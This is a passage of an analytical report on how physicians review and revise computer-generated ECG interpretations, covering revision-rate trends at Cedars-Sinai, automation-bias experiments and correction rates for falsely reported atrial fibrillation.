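Physicians can't correct more reports than they change, so the share of wrong reports they correct can't be higher than the revision rate divided by the program's error rate. If a department changes 2% of its reports and the program is wrong in 10%, at least four-fifths of the wrong reports went uncorrected. An auditor can therefore use a very low revision rate as evidence of poor review, but only if someone has measured the program's error rate on that hospital's own tracings.

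A high revision rate doesn't by itself show that physicians reviewed the reports well. Suppose that 12SL made major errors in 13.5% of reports at Cedars-Sinai, as the specialists found at the Mayo Clinic. The physicians could then have reached a revision rate of 31.3% by correcting every major error and changing about a fifth of the other reports, or by correcting no major errors and changing 36% of the others. The kind of edits they made makes the second case very unlikely, but the rate alone doesn't rule it out.

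### What selective edits prove

The edits to "sinus rhythm" are good evidence that physicians at Cedars-Sinai looked at tracings. They added the term to 1,619 reports and removed it from 1,245. A blanket habit, such as always deleting a certain phrase, would produce only additions or only removals. To make both kinds of edit, physicians have to decide which tracings show the rhythm, and the machine's text doesn't help them when it is wrong. Because the team matched terms, a few of these edits may be changes of wording, but that is unlikely to explain nearly 3,000 of them.

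The added pacemaker statements are even stronger evidence. A physician can delete a statement after reading only the machine's text, but adding one requires information from somewhere else. The obvious source is the tracing, though it could also be an earlier ECG or the patient's notes. The additions of "prolonged QT interval" are weaker evidence, because the physician could have taken them from the printed measurements.

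Deleted infarct statements are harder to interpret. If a group of physicians removes "inferior infarct" from a third of the reports that contain it, each physician may be judging case by case, or a third of them may delete it every time and the rest never. "Inferior infarct" was among the three most deleted terms both for the eight high-volume readers and for everyone else, so the deletions don't all come from one person, but many physicians could share a dislike of the phrase. Separate counts for each physician would distinguish these explanations. A physician who removes the statement from every report is probably following a rule, while one who removes it from only some has at least made a choice each time.

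The edits at Cedars-Sinai therefore show that its physicians, as a group, did not just sign whatever the machine printed. Somebody examined most of the tracings where a rhythm or a pacemaker statement changed. The edits don't show whether anyone examined the tracings for the 109,741 reports that went out unchanged, more than two-thirds of the sample.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses a machine's recommendation when it differs from their own. When the two agree, reliance is undefined, because the decision would be the same whichever recommendation the person followed. An ECG archive doesn't store the physician's independent opinion, so nobody can identify the unchanged reports on which the physician and machine would have differed.

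An unchanged report does not always mean that the physician agreed with it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of its accuracy. A physician near the end of a long queue may doubt "possible inferior infarct" but leave it in because the wording is vague enough to defend and deleting it takes extra keystrokes.

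Some physicians who edit reports probably also review the ones they leave unchanged. They can't know in advance which reports lack a pacemaker statement, so to find 50 of them they would have to look through many tracings that needed no change. But a physician can also use the machine's text to decide where to look, studying the tracings that the program labels abnormal or uncertain and signing the ones labelled normal unread. That physician's edits would also be selective and well judged, and would cluster on the more abnormal tracings, as the edits at Cedars-Sinai did. Edits to reports that the machine had called entirely normal would be better evidence of a full review, because nothing in the text would have prompted the physician to look.

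## Why physicians now change fewer reports

Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed 42.2% of machine reports in 2011–12 but only 18.4% in 2023. A better program or less careful reading could lower this rate. Chiu and colleagues published how many reports each version of the 12SL program produced in each period, and those counts show that better software can't fully explain the drop.

| Period | Reports in the sample | Share that physicians changed | Versions 16–21 | Version 22 | Version 23 |
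|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 100% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 21% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 0.2% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

The decline was uneven. The rate fell by 11 percentage points, rose to its highest level in 2015–16, and then almost halved between 2017–18 and 2019–20. Chance is unlikely to explain these swings, because a simple random sample of 9,600 reports has a margin of error of only about one percentage point.

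Chiu and colleagues suggest that physicians made fewer changes "potentially due to" improvements in the program, but they acknowledge that they could not account for staff turnover or changes in the hospital's practices. The higher revision rate for older versions fits their explanation, but different versions were mostly used in different years. About 77% of the version 20 reports date from 2011–12, and 75% of the version 23 reports date from 2023, so comparing these two versions mostly means comparing those two periods.

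### What the version counts rule out

A better test is to follow one version over time. GE Healthcare gives every release of 12SL its own number, so version 22 should have applied the same rules in 2020 as in 2015. If upgrades alone caused the fall, physicians should have kept changing version 22 reports at about the same rate. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for each version in each period, but its counts limit what the rate could have been.

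Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, the share of version 22 reports that physicians changed fell by at least 7 percentage points, even though the software version was the same. In 2015–16, physicians changed about 4,567 of 9,600 reports, of which version 22 produced 8,489 and older versions produced 1,111. Even if physicians changed every report from the older versions, they must also have changed about 3,456 version 22 reports, or 40.7%. In 2019–20, they changed about 2,601 of 11,973 reports, of which version 22 produced 7,784. Even if all the changed reports came from version 22, the rate for that version was only 33.4%. The true fall was probably much larger, because both assumptions are extreme. If physicians changed the same share of each version's reports within each period, the rate for version 22 fell from about 48% to 22%.

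The drop between 2017–18 and 2019–20 gives a tighter limit. In 2017–18, versions 20, 21 and 22 produced all the reports, and physicians changed 39.4% of them. In 2019–20, the same three versions produced 10,251 reports. Physicians changed at most 25.4% of these, even assuming they changed none of the version 23 reports, so the rate fell by at least 14 points. The mix of the three versions shifted slightly, which accounts for at most about 4 of those points.

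Physicians also sometimes changed a larger share of reports as newer software spread, the opposite of what we would expect if upgrades explained the decline. The rate of changes rose by 17 points between 2013–14 and 2015–16, while version 22 was replacing older versions. It fell in 2017–18, when older versions made up a larger share again, and rose in 2021–22 as version 23 spread.

Upgrades could still have had a smaller benefit. Version 23 produced nearly all the reports in 2023, when physicians changed between 16.7% and 18.8% of its reports. If they changed its reports at the same rate in 2021–22, they must have changed about a third of the version 22 reports in that period, which would make version 23 a clear improvement. However, a third is also about the highest rate at which they could have changed version 22 reports in 2019–20, and they could have reached it only if they changed no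 reports from any other version.

GE's published timeline lists some of the program's changes, though not by version number. Those from 2010 to 2017 include better detection of pacemaker signals, a neural-network tool for suspected heart attacks, new measurements of the T wave, new criteria for thickened heart muscle, and recognition of the Brugada pattern, a sign of a rare inherited rhythm disorder. The pacemaker change could well have reduced physicians' edits, since "electronic ventricular pacemaker" was one of the terms they added most often. The timeline mentions no general overhaul of the rules for old infarcts or sinus rhythm, two other findings that physicians edited heavily, but it covers only highlights and may omit smaller corrections.

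A hospital can also change what the program prints without upgrading it. For example, it can switch on a line at the top of the report that reads "Critical Test Result: Long QTc", and choose the QTc value that triggers it. The archive can add its own text comparing the tracing with an earlier one. If Cedars-Sinai changed such settings between 2016 and 2019, physicians may have received different text from the same version. New electrocardiographs could have a similar effect, because how well the program detects pacemakers depends partly on how finely the machine samples the signal. Such changes could explain part of the fall in the rate for version 22 even if physicians read reports the same way throughout.

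### Different readers, patients and samples

Different physicians may also be reading the tracings. Suppose two readers share a hospital's ECGs equally, and one changes 60% of reports while the other changes 24%, so the hospital's rate is 42%. If the first reader retires and the successor changes 12%, the rate drops to 18%, even though the program is the same and no reader has changed their habits.

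The Cedars-Sinai sample is particularly vulnerable to this effect. Each of the eight high-volume readers contributed 10,000 reports over the thirteen years, more than the whole sample contains for 2015–16, so one of them could have almost entirely determined the rate for that period. When the eight modified a report that contained a pacemaker term, they deleted the term more often than other readers did (76.0% vs. 51.3% of the time).

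Physicians differ even more in how much they edit other kinds of machine-written text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of clinic notes drafted by software that listens to the visit, each physician's average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Clinic notes leave more room for personal style than ECG reports do, so the range among cardiologists is probably narrower. But in a department where a few people read most of the ECGs, much less variation is enough to make the rate of changed reports jump when one of them leaves.

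Turnover also complicates the finding that mid-career physicians edit the most. If many of them did most of their reading in 2011–12, their high rate may reflect the period rather than their experience. A change in the mix of career stages may also have produced part of the trend. Chiu and colleagues report the two comparisons separately, so neither is adjusted for the other.

A change in the mix of patients is a weaker explanation. Revision rates ranged only from 32.1% on general wards to 33.8% in intensive care, so moving tracings between those departments would hardly affect the total. Pacemakers matter more, but even with the large gap that Poon and colleagues found in New York between patients with and without them, the share of tracings from pacemaker patients would have to fall by about 35 percentage points to lower the revision rate by 24 points. That is implausible, because it is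 more than four times the entire share of such patients in New York. Several smaller shifts could still have contributed.

The sample covers the years very unevenly. If Cedars-Sinai recorded a steady 59,000 or so ECGs a year, the sample includes roughly 8% of the tracings from 2015–16 and 70% of those from 2023. The tracings that remained from the thinly covered years may have been harder to read or otherwise unusual. That might explain why physicians changed so many reports in 2015–16, but the samples for 2013–14 and 2019–20 are nearly as thin and have much lower rates of change. Excluding physicians who changed almost every report could also distort the trend. If they worked mainly in the early years, the hospital's rate of changed reports fell more steeply than the published figures show.

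No other hospital appears to have published a long series that would show whether the fall was local. GE Healthcare's guide, citing studies from 1982 to 2006, says that about 10–15% of computer interpretations need some editing before a cardiologist finds them acceptable. The rate at Cedars-Sinai was still higher than that in 2023. One of the cited studies, by Swartz and Teichholz in 1982, covered 39,238 ECGs and found that the reviewing physician agreed with 12SL's overall classification, such as "normal" or "abnormal", in 96.3% of cases. Another, by Crevasse and Ariet in 1987, reported 90.4% agreement between computer and physician on more than 20,000 tracings. Agreement on a classification is easier to reach than agreement on every word, so these figures can't be used to extend the Cedars-Sinai trend back in time. They do show that physicians could record high agreement with much older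 software than Cedars-Sinai used.

### Fewer errors, fewer corrections or less rewording

We can infer little from the two end points, as a calculation with invented error rates shows. Suppose physicians never change a correct report, so the revision rate is the machine error rate multiplied by the correction rate. If the program is wrong in 47% of reports in 2011–12 and physicians correct 90% of those, the revision rate is about 42%. If the program is wrong in only 20% of reports by 2023 and physicians still correct 90% of the errors, the revision rate is about 18%.

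Now suppose that the program did not improve and was still wrong in 47% of reports in 2023, but that physicians corrected only 39% of the errors. The revision rate would again be about 18%, but about 287 of every 1,000 reports would go out with an uncorrected error, compared with 20 in the first case. A mixture of the two explanations would also give a rate of about 18%, for example if the program were wrong in 30% of reports and physicians corrected 61% of the errors.

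An error rate of 47% is probably too high. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reported errors in only 39.5% of machine reports, even under a strict Polish reading, and those reports came from another manufacturer's program. If physicians at Cedars-Sinai had made no needless edits in 2011–12, the error rate there would have been at least 42.2%, the share of reports they revised. It seems likely that they were also changing acceptable reports, and that some of the later decline in revisions came from doing this less.

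Less rewording could alone account for the whole trend. Suppose the program made major errors in 13.5% of reports throughout, the rate specialists found at the Mayo Clinic, and physicians always corrected 90% of them. If physicians also changed 35% of the other reports in 2011–12 but only 7% in 2023, the revision rate would fall from about 42% to 18%, with no change in the program's accuracy or in physicians' ability to catch major errors. Physicians might reword less because their department agreed to leave "cannot rule out anterior infarct" alone, or because they got tired of retyping phrases in free text.

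Growing deference to the program is harder to establish than the other explanations. Chiu and colleagues mention automation bias as a concern, particularly for less experienced doctors, but they did not measure whether physicians have become more inclined to accept wrong statements. Showing that would require evidence that physicians now correct a smaller share of the program's errors than they did in 2011.

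The kinds of edits physicians made in each period would provide some evidence of why they now change fewer reports. If they had only stopped rewording, they would delete fewer phrases they disliked but would still correct wrong rhythms and add missing pacemaker statements as often as before. If they had stopped looking at tracings, those corrections and additions would become rarer too. A better program would also make them rarer, so an auditor would need to measure the program's accuracy separately. The paper's counts of added and deleted terms pool all thirteen years, so they can't be used to compare periods.

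De Bie and colleagues compared seven programs, including version 22 of 12SL. A hospital could likewise test the program separately from its physicians by running stored recordings through versions 20 and 23 and having cardiologists judge both sets of reports without knowing which version produced them. The difference would show how much the program had improved on the same tracings, unaffected by staff turnover or the confirming physicians' habits.

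### Edits to reports from neural networks

The versions of 12SL at Cedars-Sinai relied mainly on written rules. Newer programs use neural networks, which learn to interpret ECGs from large numbers of examples, and they could further reduce the need for edits. In the Mayo Clinic comparison by Kashou and colleagues, the three specialists judged an average of 8.2% of the neural network's reports unacceptable, compared with 13.5% for 12SL and 6.0% for the final reports that cardiologists had signed.

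All three specialists ranked the sources in the same order on this measure. They agreed much less about individual reports, especially the signed ones. Their agreement was 0.50 for the 12SL reports and 0.22 for the signed reports, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One specialist wanted at least a minor change in about a third of the reports from every source. If that specialist had been the confirming physician, replacing 12SL with the network would barely have lowered the revision rate.

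Averaged over the three specialists, 36.1% of 12SL reports and 29.5% of the network's reports needed some change. If physicians made all of those changes, switching to the network would lower the revision rate by less than 7 points. At Cedars-Sinai, the rate fell by 24 points while the hospital moved through successive versions of 12SL. To explain that whole fall, the upgrades would have needed more than three times the effect of replacing 12SL with a neural network. This isn't proof that something else contributed, because the two hospitals differ.

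The comparison would have missed any error that appeared in all three texts, because the specialists never reviewed the 205 tracings on which the texts matched. Such errors are plausible because the texts aren't independent. The Mayo cardiologists started from the 12SL report, and the network learned from the reports they signed. *A comprehensive artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram interpretation program* (Kashou, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes training an earlier form of the network on about 1.75 million Mayo ECGs, with the cardiologists' final readings as the right answers. If a cardiologist had left a wrong "inferior infarct" in place, the training would have treated it as correct.

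Training on signed reports also makes the revision rate harder to interpret. A network trained on a department's reports learns the department's preferred wording as well as its diagnoses, so physicians will have less to reword. The network may also repeat mistakes that those physicians habitually overlook, and they will probably overlook them again. The revision rate would then fall for three reasons (fewer errors, more familiar wording and errors that physicians miss), and only the first means the reports are more accurate.

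In the Mayo comparison, specialists judged archived tracings, and no physician used the neural network's text to write a report for a patient. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless cite the comparison as evidence from real-world implementation that neural-network reports need fewer major edits. Kashou and colleagues themselves described a live test, followed by a cardiologist's over-read, as the next step.

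No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how often physicians edit such reports in routine care. The system in *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) could supply the data, because clinicians confirm, modify or reject each suggestion and the platform stores the finished reports for audit. However, it analyses ambulatory recordings, which clinicians read differently from ten-second tracings.

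Developers of programs that write full ECG reports have mostly tested them in other ways. For *ECG-R1* (2026), four cardiologists rated the interpretations, giving the new model an average accuracy score of 4.34 and an older one 3.89. *ECG-LENS* (2026) compared machine-written reports with reference reports, partly by how many words they shared, and acknowledged that the program still sometimes makes findings up. Neither approach predicts how many reports a confirming physician would change. One wrong word, such as "flutter" for "fibrillation", hardly affects a word-overlap score but requires an edit.

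Language models may also give physicians new kinds of text to check. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) had language models write reports on 1,083 patient records from a public ECG collection, with and without a library of diagnostic criteria. With the same instructions and report format, 17.4% of reports written without the library cited a criterion that the patient's measurements did not support, and access to the library raised this to 31.1%. The library did not help find more cases of thickened heart muscle. When the researchers limited it to 14 criteria that software could check against the measurements, 13.8% of reports cited an unsupported criterion.

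When a computer ECG report gives reasons for its diagnosis, the physician has to check those reasons as well as the diagnosis. A careful physician might therefore edit more reports than before, even if the diagnoses are more accurate. Another might see a correct diagnosis with a convincing explanation and sign the report, leaving a false claim about a measurement in the patient's record.

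## Whether physicians correct the machine when it is wrong

To find the correction rate, researchers have to reread old tracings and then look up what the original physicians did with the wrong reports. Most who have tried this studied atrial fibrillation. Programs fairly often report it when it is absent, and an expert can usually tell whether the report is right by looking for P waves. The diagnosis can also lead a physician to prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding.

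### False atrial fibrillation in hospital records

Bogun and colleagues retrieved 2,298 hospital ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a GE program had labelled atrial fibrillation. They reread the tracings and found the label wrong on 442 (19%), from 382 patients. Their 2004 paper, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, followed the treating physicians. A 2006 paper by Anh, Krishnan and Bogun used the same ECGs and also looked at the cardiologists who over-read them.

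The treating physician failed to correct the false label in time for 92 of the 382 patients. Among these 92, physicians ordered unnecessary tests for 90 (98%) and started inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, in 39 (42%). The false reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes, in 43 (47%). The paper gives these numbers as shares of all 382 patients, which makes them look small (10% for treatment, for example). The diagnosis is also hard to remove, because a rhythm that comes and goes will often be absent and so a normal ECG the following month doesn't disprove it.

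According to the 2006 paper, over-reading cardiologists corrected 72% of the false atrial fibrillation labels. Cardiologists reading their own patients' ECGs corrected 94%, and other treating physicians corrected 71%. If the 72% applies to all 442 tracings, about 124 false labels stayed in the signed record.

A false label in such a hospital goes uncorrected only if two physicians miss it. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss it about 7% of the time (24% of 28%). But very small P waves are hard for everyone to see, so the true figure is probably higher and could be as high as 24%.

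### Whether knowing the patient helps

Anh and colleagues thought the cardiologists did better with their own patients because they knew the patients. Specialist training can't explain the gap between 94% and 72%, since both groups were cardiologists. A cardiologist who saw a patient last month with a regular rhythm and frequent extra beats, for example, has good reason to doubt a computer reading of "atrial fibrillation" today.

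But the two groups differed in other ways. A cardiologist in clinic reads a handful of tracings and must then decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, while an over-reader works through a queue and leaves that decision to someone else. The groups also read different tracings, which weren't randomly assigned, and those from cardiologists' own patients may have been easier to read.

Knowing the patient can't be the whole explanation, because the other treating physicians also knew their patients but corrected no more false labels than cardiologists reading strangers' ECGs. Familiarity may make up for weaker ECG skills, in which case skill and familiarity would each raise the correction rate by roughly 20 percentage points. To check that, researchers would need a fourth group, non-specialists reading ECGs from patients they had never met.

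The 94% probably rests on a modest number of cases. In the 2004 paper, treating physicians of all kinds corrected the label for 76% of patients. Assuming both papers counted cases the same way, 94% and 71% average to 76% only if cardiologists treated about a fifth of the patients, or roughly 83 people, and missed the error in about five. Five more misses would have lowered their rate to 88%, still far above 72%, so the gap is probably real, though its cause is uncertain.

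### Corrections and new mistakes in the same sample

Bogun's group looked only at labels that were wrong, so their figures don't show how often physicians changed a correct label to a wrong one. Smith and colleagues published enough data to work this out. They started with 24,123 consecutive ECGs that a conventional program, Veritas, had interpreted and physicians had over-read. A new neural network from the company Cardiologs then interpreted the same tracings. One program or the other reported atrial fibrillation on 858 of them, and the team randomly selected 500 of these for experts to judge.

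Veritas was right on 80.2% of the 500 tracings and the over-read reports on 90.0%. Where Veritas was wrong, the over-read was right 62% of the time. These percentages fix the number of tracings in each group:

| | Over-read right | Over-read wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas right | 389 | 12 | 401 |
| Veritas wrong | 61 | 38 | 99 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Physicians therefore corrected 61 of the program's 99 errors and turned 12 correct readings into wrong ones. The paper's confidence interval for the 62%, from 52% to 71%, is what one would expect from 61 cases out of 99. The paper's other counts are also consistent with these figures. The experts found atrial fibrillation on 399 tracings and another rhythm on 101, so at least 300 of Veritas's 401 correct readings must have been true cases of atrial fibrillation. In some of the 12 new mistakes, a physician probably removed real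 atrial fibrillation from the report, which could leave a patient without a drug they needed.

The physicians changed at least 73 diagnoses here, and about one in six of those changes made the report worse, which an auditor who counted only edits could not detect. Still, the physicians changed 62% of the wrong readings and only 3% of the correct ones. A fixed habit of rewording can't explain that difference, just as it can't explain the selective edits at Cedars-Sinai, so the physicians had presumably looked at the tracing in most cases.

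The pool of 858 excluded any tracing on which both programs missed atrial fibrillation. In a separate random sample of 1,473 ECGs, experts found 39 with atrial fibrillation. Veritas had detected 87% of these, so it missed about five. We can therefore learn little from the 62% about how physicians handle a report that fails to mention atrial fibrillation.

The paper also compares the physicians' 62% with the neural network's 90% on the same 99 tracings. This gap is weaker evidence against the physicians than it appears, because the tracings were selected for Veritas's errors, and any reader that tends to make different errors will do well on them. The network made 44 errors across all 500 tracings, and Veritas was right on about 34 of those (77%), so one could equally present the older program as a good check on the newer one. The network's overall score was 91.2%, which was not significantly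 different from that of the over-read reports.

Cardiologs funded the work by Smith and colleagues, and a low score for physicians helps the company sell its product. The study's weak point is the experts' verdict on difficult tracings. If the experts were wrong about some of the 38 uncorrected errors, the physicians did better than the paper suggests. But Smith's 62% isn't far from the 72% in Bogun's material, where the researchers were testing a GE program and no rival product. Smith's sample had only 99 errors, so chance could account for most of the gap.

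### Primary care physicians in southern Sweden

The lowest correction rate comes from primary care. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) collected every adult ECG for which the program's report mentioned either rhythm, from about half a year of recordings at the 31 health centres of one Swedish region. They kept the first from each patient, 988 in all. Two experienced readers reviewed them, and a heart rhythm specialist checked the ones the program seemed to have misread.

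The program was wrong on 89 of the 988 labels (9%). False labels were much more common for atrial flutter (27 of 80) than for atrial fibrillation (62 of 908). Extra beats were the most common cause of false labels, because they make the rhythm irregular even when every normal beat has its P wave.

The records of 77 of these patients contained the physicians' own readings. The physicians had accepted the false label in 36 cases and corrected it in 41 (53%). Twelve patients started an anticoagulant they didn't need. None had a major bleed, and five of the twelve later got the right diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional clinic that supervises anticoagulant treatment. Physicians also sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm.

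These were treating physicians, so their 53% doesn't measure what a confirming cardiologist does. It is evidence against the idea that knowing the patient is what matters most in correcting the machine. Almost half of the patients had come for a routine appointment, for example for high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% because of palpitations, so although the physicians knew their patients, they often knew nothing relevant to the heart rhythm.

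Skill seems to have mattered more. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist to look at the tracing, and the false label was removed every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians working alone corrected 32 of 68, or 47%. But a cardiologist asked about one puzzling ECG is in a very different position from one with a queue to clear, because the request is a sign that the machine may be wrong.

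Some of the errors in the paper's examples were much easier to spot than others. On one tracing, movement of the patient's left leg had produced waves that the program mistook for atrial flutter. Lead I, which compares the two arms and doesn't involve the leg, showed no such waves, so a physician who checked it could see that the flutter wasn't real. On another tracing, labelled atrial fibrillation, the only visible P waves were small and clearest in a single chest lead, so a physician could genuinely look for them and still miss them.

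Lindow and colleagues also cite a hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, in which physicians corrected 85% of a Philips program's false reports of atrial fibrillation. Published correction rates for this diagnosis range from 53% to 94%, depending on who reads the ECG and for whom.

### How much of the failure the machine's text causes

A physician who leaves "atrial fibrillation" on a tracing of a normal rhythm may have followed the computer's interpretation, or may have examined the tracing carefully and misread it. Only the first error is automation bias. Researchers can't distinguish the two from hospital records, because every physician in them had the computer's interpretation available. They can do so in an experiment by showing physicians the same tracings with and without the interpretation.

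Tsai and colleagues tested this in 2003 with 23 tracings and 30 internal medicine residents, who are physicians still in specialist training. The tracings were in two equally difficult sets, and each half of the residents had the computer's interpretations for a different set. According to Lindow and colleagues' summary, correct interpretations raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%, and incorrect ones lowered it from 57% to 48%.

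The machine's wrong text misled residents, but it caused only a minority of their mistakes. They misread 52 of every 100 tracings with it and would have misread 43 without it. If hospital physicians behaved the same way, removing the machine's text would prevent only about a sixth of the errors they fail to correct. Better ECG training would be a more promising remedy for the rest.

In the same figures, the computer's text raised the residents' accuracy by 15 points when it was right and lowered it by 9 when it was wrong, so it helps on balance if the program is right in more than about three-eighths of cases. With a program that is right four times out of five, their accuracy would rise by about 10 points. Trusting the program somewhat will therefore usually help a reader, which makes the habit hard to break for the cases where it does harm.

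In an earlier trial, physicians accepted wrong statements far more often. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave forty family physicians and general internists around Minneapolis and St Paul ten short case histories, each with an ECG. The computer's report improved their diagnoses overall. But on two of the tracings it gave the wrong rhythm, and even with the histories, only 24% of the physicians corrected one of these errors and 10% the other. Two tracings are very few, and we can't tell from these percentages alone how many physicians would have recognised the rhythm without the report.

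#### Wrong answers planted on ordinary tracings

The ECGs that programs misread are often hard for physicians too. To avoid this problem, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, made up the errors themselves. They chose 100 ECGs, some normal and some with common abnormalities, on which three experienced cardiologists had agreed. Fifteen junior fellows in cardiology and fifteen in other branches of internal medicine, all at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, read every ECG three times, four weeks apart. In one reading, they had no proposed diagnosis. In another, they saw a single proposal, deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, which they could confirm or replace with their own diagnosis. In the last, they chose from four proposals, one of which was always correct.

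The version with a single proposal is close to how a physician confirms a computer reading on a screen. The cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong proposals and the other readers accepted 42.3%, but with so few readers the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups read the same tracings less accurately with a wrong proposal than they had with none. The difficulty of the ECGs therefore can't explain the drop, which makes this better evidence of automation bias than any hospital archive can provide.

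The size of the drop is less clear. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), a second analysis of the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong proposal reduced accuracy by 43.2% among the cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others. These figures are probably relative reductions, or comparisons with readings made when the proposal was correct. They can hardly be percentage points lost through acceptance alone, because they exceed the share of wrong proposals that each group accepted.

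The cardiology fellows rejected 69% of the wrong proposals, which is between the 62% and 72% from hospital practice, but the figures are not directly comparable. A fellow could reject a proposal and still write down another wrong diagnosis. The fellows also had no time limit, and users soon become suspicious of a machine that is wrong half the time, whereas a cardiologist who has seen thousands of mostly correct reports has learned to trust them. On the other hand, the fellows were on average only in their third year of training after medical school, and they had no clinical details and no earlier ECG to compare.

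Both groups did better with four proposals than with one or none, except when the single proposal was correct. Novotny and colleagues suggest that programs should print several possible diagnoses, so that the reader has to choose between them. This may well make readers think harder, but part of the benefit came from the study's design. The four proposals always included the right answer, which a real program can't guarantee, and a reader who guessed among them would have been right a quarter of the time.

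The fellows also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, but the ratings poorly predicted whether their readings were correct. Non-specialists gave their correct readings an average of 6.96 without a proposal and 7.36 with one. The cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even when their readings were dangerously wrong. A physician's sincere assurance that they checked a tracing carefully is therefore weak evidence that the reading is correct.

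#### An effect on treatment but not on the reading

In one experiment, the computer's text changed what physicians wanted to do but not what they wrote. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) presented a case to 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine, who each took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some included a false computer statement of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching part of the heart muscle), while the rest had no interpretation.

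The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly. But 30% of the residents shown the false statement recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through the heart's arteries, compared with 10% of those not shown it. Even among residents who had concluded that the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those shown the statement recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those not shown it. Apparently, seeing the same conclusion in the computer report made them more willing to act on their own.

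This result comes from a single tracing in a classroom. If the effect is general, a machine statement can change how a treating physician treats a patient even when the physician disagrees with it or reads the tracing independently. Comparing the machine's text with the signed text would not reveal that influence.

#### Cardiologists are the least tested

Few of the physicians whose signatures matter most have taken part in the experiments. All the participants in the three experiments from 2003 onwards were still in training, and Hillson's participants were generalists. The fellows in Brno included future cardiologists but no consultants, because the researchers could not spare senior staff for 300 readings each.

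In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) had 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs. These were 40 closely matched pairs, with a computer interpretation on only one tracing in each pair. With the computer's help, the cardiologists agreed better with an expert benchmark and reported no more false abnormalities. The result is reassuring, but it averages over all the tracings. Since the computer was presumably right about most of them, the cardiologists could have accepted every one of its mistakes and still agreed better with the benchmark overall.

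In mammography, wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that on mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, while that of very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rating a mammogram on a graded scale involves more judgment than deciding whether P waves are present, so cardiologists reading rhythms may be harder to sway, though they are probably not immune.

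### When the machine misses the abnormality

Nearly all of this evidence concerns false alarms, such as a report of "atrial fibrillation" for a patient who doesn't have it. Those words at least draw the physician's attention to the rhythm, whereas a report of "sinus rhythm" for a patient who is in atrial fibrillation does not.

Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, sent 40 Apple Watch tracings to primary care physicians in Israel, and 196 completed the questionnaire. Half of the tracings showed atrial fibrillation and half a normal sinus rhythm. In each half, the watch had classified ten correctly and ten incorrectly. The physicians saw the watch's classification with each tracing. Smartwatch ECGs have one lead instead of twelve, so the results don't carry over directly to hospital ECGs.

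A wrong verdict from the watch multiplied the physicians' odds of misreading atrial fibrillation by 32 and their odds of misreading a normal rhythm by 16.5. They misread 25.8% of the tracings with atrial fibrillation. If the odds ratio of 32 applied directly to that total, they would have misread about half of those the watch labelled normal and about 3% of those it labelled correctly. For normal rhythms, the same calculation gives about 45% when the watch was wrong and 5% when it was right. These figures are rough because the published ratios may adjust for other features of the tracings, such as interference.

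They also count answers such as "another rhythm" and "I don't know" as misreadings, so a misreading doesn't always mean the physician accepted the watch's label. Physicians called only 13.2% of the normal tracings atrial fibrillation. Even if the watch had mislabelled all of those tracings, physicians would have accepted only about 26% of its false alarms.

When the watch missed atrial fibrillation, physicians answering the questionnaire had more reason to suspect it than they would in a hospital queue, because every case described a 70-year-old man with palpitations and asked only about his rhythm. The watch had actually made these errors, so some of the tracings were probably hard to read with or without its verdict. Frequent practice with this kind of recording made a difference to accuracy in atrial fibrillation, but years of clinical experience did not. This fits the Swedish result better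 than the idea that senior physicians are less likely to be misled.

### What a correction rate of 62% to 72% means

In the two hospital studies, over-readers corrected 72% and 62% of the program's errors about atrial fibrillation, and those in the second study left 97% of the program's correct readings unchanged. Physicians who signed every report unread would correct almost no errors, so these physicians were doing a great deal of real review. But they also left 28% and 38% of the errors uncorrected, which is a lot for a check that professional societies treat as the patient's protection against the program's mistakes.

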